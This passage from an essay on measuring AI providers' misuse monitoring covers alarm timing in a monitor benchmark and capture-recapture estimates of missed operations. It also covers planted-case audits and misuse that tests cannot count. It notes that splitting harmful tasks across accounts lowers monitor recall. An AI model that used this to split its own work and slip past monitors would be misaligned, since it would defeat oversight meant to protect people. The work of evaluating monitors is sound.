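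Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early alarm could interrupt legitimate work if the monitor blocks the agent automatically. But if an investigator reviews the account later, an early alarm still leads to the right account, so recall is the better measure of how many abusers the provider would miss.

How to count alarms on refusals is also open to interpretation. In some records, the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these records. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as false because the agent did no harm. But a provider looking for misuse would probably want to know about a refused request, because it can be valuable evidence about the person who made it. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked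 for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The recall figures are high partly because the test is easier than real monitoring. Each record contains the whole task, so the monitor does not have to find its parts in different clusters or link several accounts. Recall was lower when Brown and colleagues spread attacks over separate accounts, although they also allowed fewer false positives. A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for most providers, and a stricter setting would catch fewer attacks.

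The traffic is also artificial, because Gemma wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tools. Models also labelled the point at which harm began in the split tasks. When a different model relabelled 40 records, it chose the same message as the first in 67.5% of them. The researchers picked the best alarm settings using the same records they then scored. When they fixed the settings in advance, the share of timely alarms on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average for the Gemma monitors.

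Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show how well a monitor would perform against someone trying to defeat it. They plan to release the records, which will let others check the results. Developers will also be able to tune their monitors to these cases, so scores could rise without any improvement on real traffic.

### Comparing two independent lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the total number of harmful operations from real cases, without anyone having to invent them. Suppose a provider finds 80 operations, outsiders find 20, and 8 are on both lists. The provider found 8 of the outsiders' 20, which suggests a recall of 40%. The estimated total is therefore

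$$N = \frac{80 \times 20}{8} = 200$$

The two lists together contain 92 different operations, so about 108 of the estimated 200 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap of 8 matches out of 20. The provider's recall could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, which gives a total between about 130 and 365.

A bigger problem is that the lists are rarely independent, because each side tips off the other. Suppose the outsiders tell the provider about the 12 operations it missed. The provider's list grows to 92 and now contains all 20 of the outsiders' cases, so the estimate becomes

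$$N = \frac{92 \times 20}{20} = 92$$

The method now gives an estimate of zero missed operations, although the 108 undiscovered operations are still running. Such exchanges do happen, as when Meta tipped off OpenAI and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic. They help stop misuse, so a provider should not give them up to improve the estimate. It can record how it first found each case and leave out the cases that came from tips when it compares the lists. This correction is imperfect, since the provider might have found some of those cases by itself later. Outsiders cannot make the correction unless threat reports disclose how each case was found.

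Both sides may also find the same conspicuous operations. Suppose there are 1,000 operations, and 800 are so well hidden that neither side can find them. If the provider finds 80 of the other 200 and the outsiders find 20, including 8 that the provider also found, the estimate is still 200, because it covers only the operations that each side had some chance of finding.

The estimate can be too high if the lists cover different kinds of misuse. A provider might find mostly spammers, while a security company finds mostly malware at its clients. If the lists shared only 2 cases, the formula would give 800. Companies also use different names for the same actor, which makes matches easy to miss. For example, Anthropic calls a Russian espionage group GTG-20006, and its findings are consistent with public reports about a group called Midnight Blizzard. Missing one of the 8 matches would raise the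 estimate from 200 to 229.

The best outside list would come from people who searched without the provider's help. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, a system that collected more than 750,000 custom GPTs over eight months. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The researchers used a model's ratings and manual checks to find thousands that broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI could compare that list with the violations it had already found and estimate its recall for custom GPTs. The result would not apply to private conversations, which outsiders cannot collect in this way.

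Public posts could provide another list. In one Russian case, OpenAI found that six of seven tweets generated from a single prompt had appeared under different accounts on X. A social media company could also send a provider a random sample of fraudulent posts it had removed. The provider would search its stored answers for matching text, identify the accounts that generated it, and count how many it had already flagged. This would measure recall for one type of misuse, as long as the operators had not edited the text much before posting it.

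### What an outside audit could check

A provider that writes its own planted tests has an interest in a good result and may miss weaknesses that an outsider would think of. An independent auditor could choose the cases and keep them secret until the test is over. The auditor would not need to read real users' conversations, because the test depends only on what happened to the planted ones.

An audit of live monitoring would require more cooperation than the American and British AI institutes needed to evaluate OpenAI's cyber model. The auditor would need accounts on the live service. The provider would have to let its investigators spend time on fake cases without knowing which were fake, and show the auditor its records of their findings.

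The auditor should report recall for each type of misuse, the false positive rate at the same setting, and the number of planted cases. A monitor could have an overall recall of 90% if it found every spam network but no split tasks. A provider could also reach a high recall by flagging a large share of its customers. For the same reason, a law that required providers to publish only the number of accounts they ban would be a poor check on monitoring, and it might encourage them to ban more innocent people.

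### Misuse that the tests cannot count

These methods all need observable traffic. For open-weight models on private machines, a planted test would always give a recall of zero, which is correct but does not show how many real abusers there are. Comparing lists also fails, because the provider's list contains no such cases and the formula would have to divide by an overlap of zero.

Outside evidence can still show that some local misuse exists. In the Chinese law enforcement case, the user's reports mentioned locally deployed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about these models only because the user asked ChatGPT to polish the reports. It found online activity that matched parts of the user's account, but the reports do not show how many other groups use local models this way.

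Under zero data retention (ZDR), testers can send planted examples of misuse and count how many the classifiers flag, but they cannot test a search through past conversations. Results from consumer accounts may not apply to ZDR accounts, since business customers use the models differently. Where the customer stores the conversation history, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer systems, it could plant its own test cases and send the provider only the results.

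Providers could also jointly test whether they can detect split tasks, by giving each company one part of a task and seeing whether anyone connects the parts. This would measure how well the companies share information, but not how many people divide tasks this way. Misuse whose text and account details match legitimate work is just as hard to count. Planting a request that either an attacker or a penetration tester could have written would not show how many of the people who send such requests are attackers.
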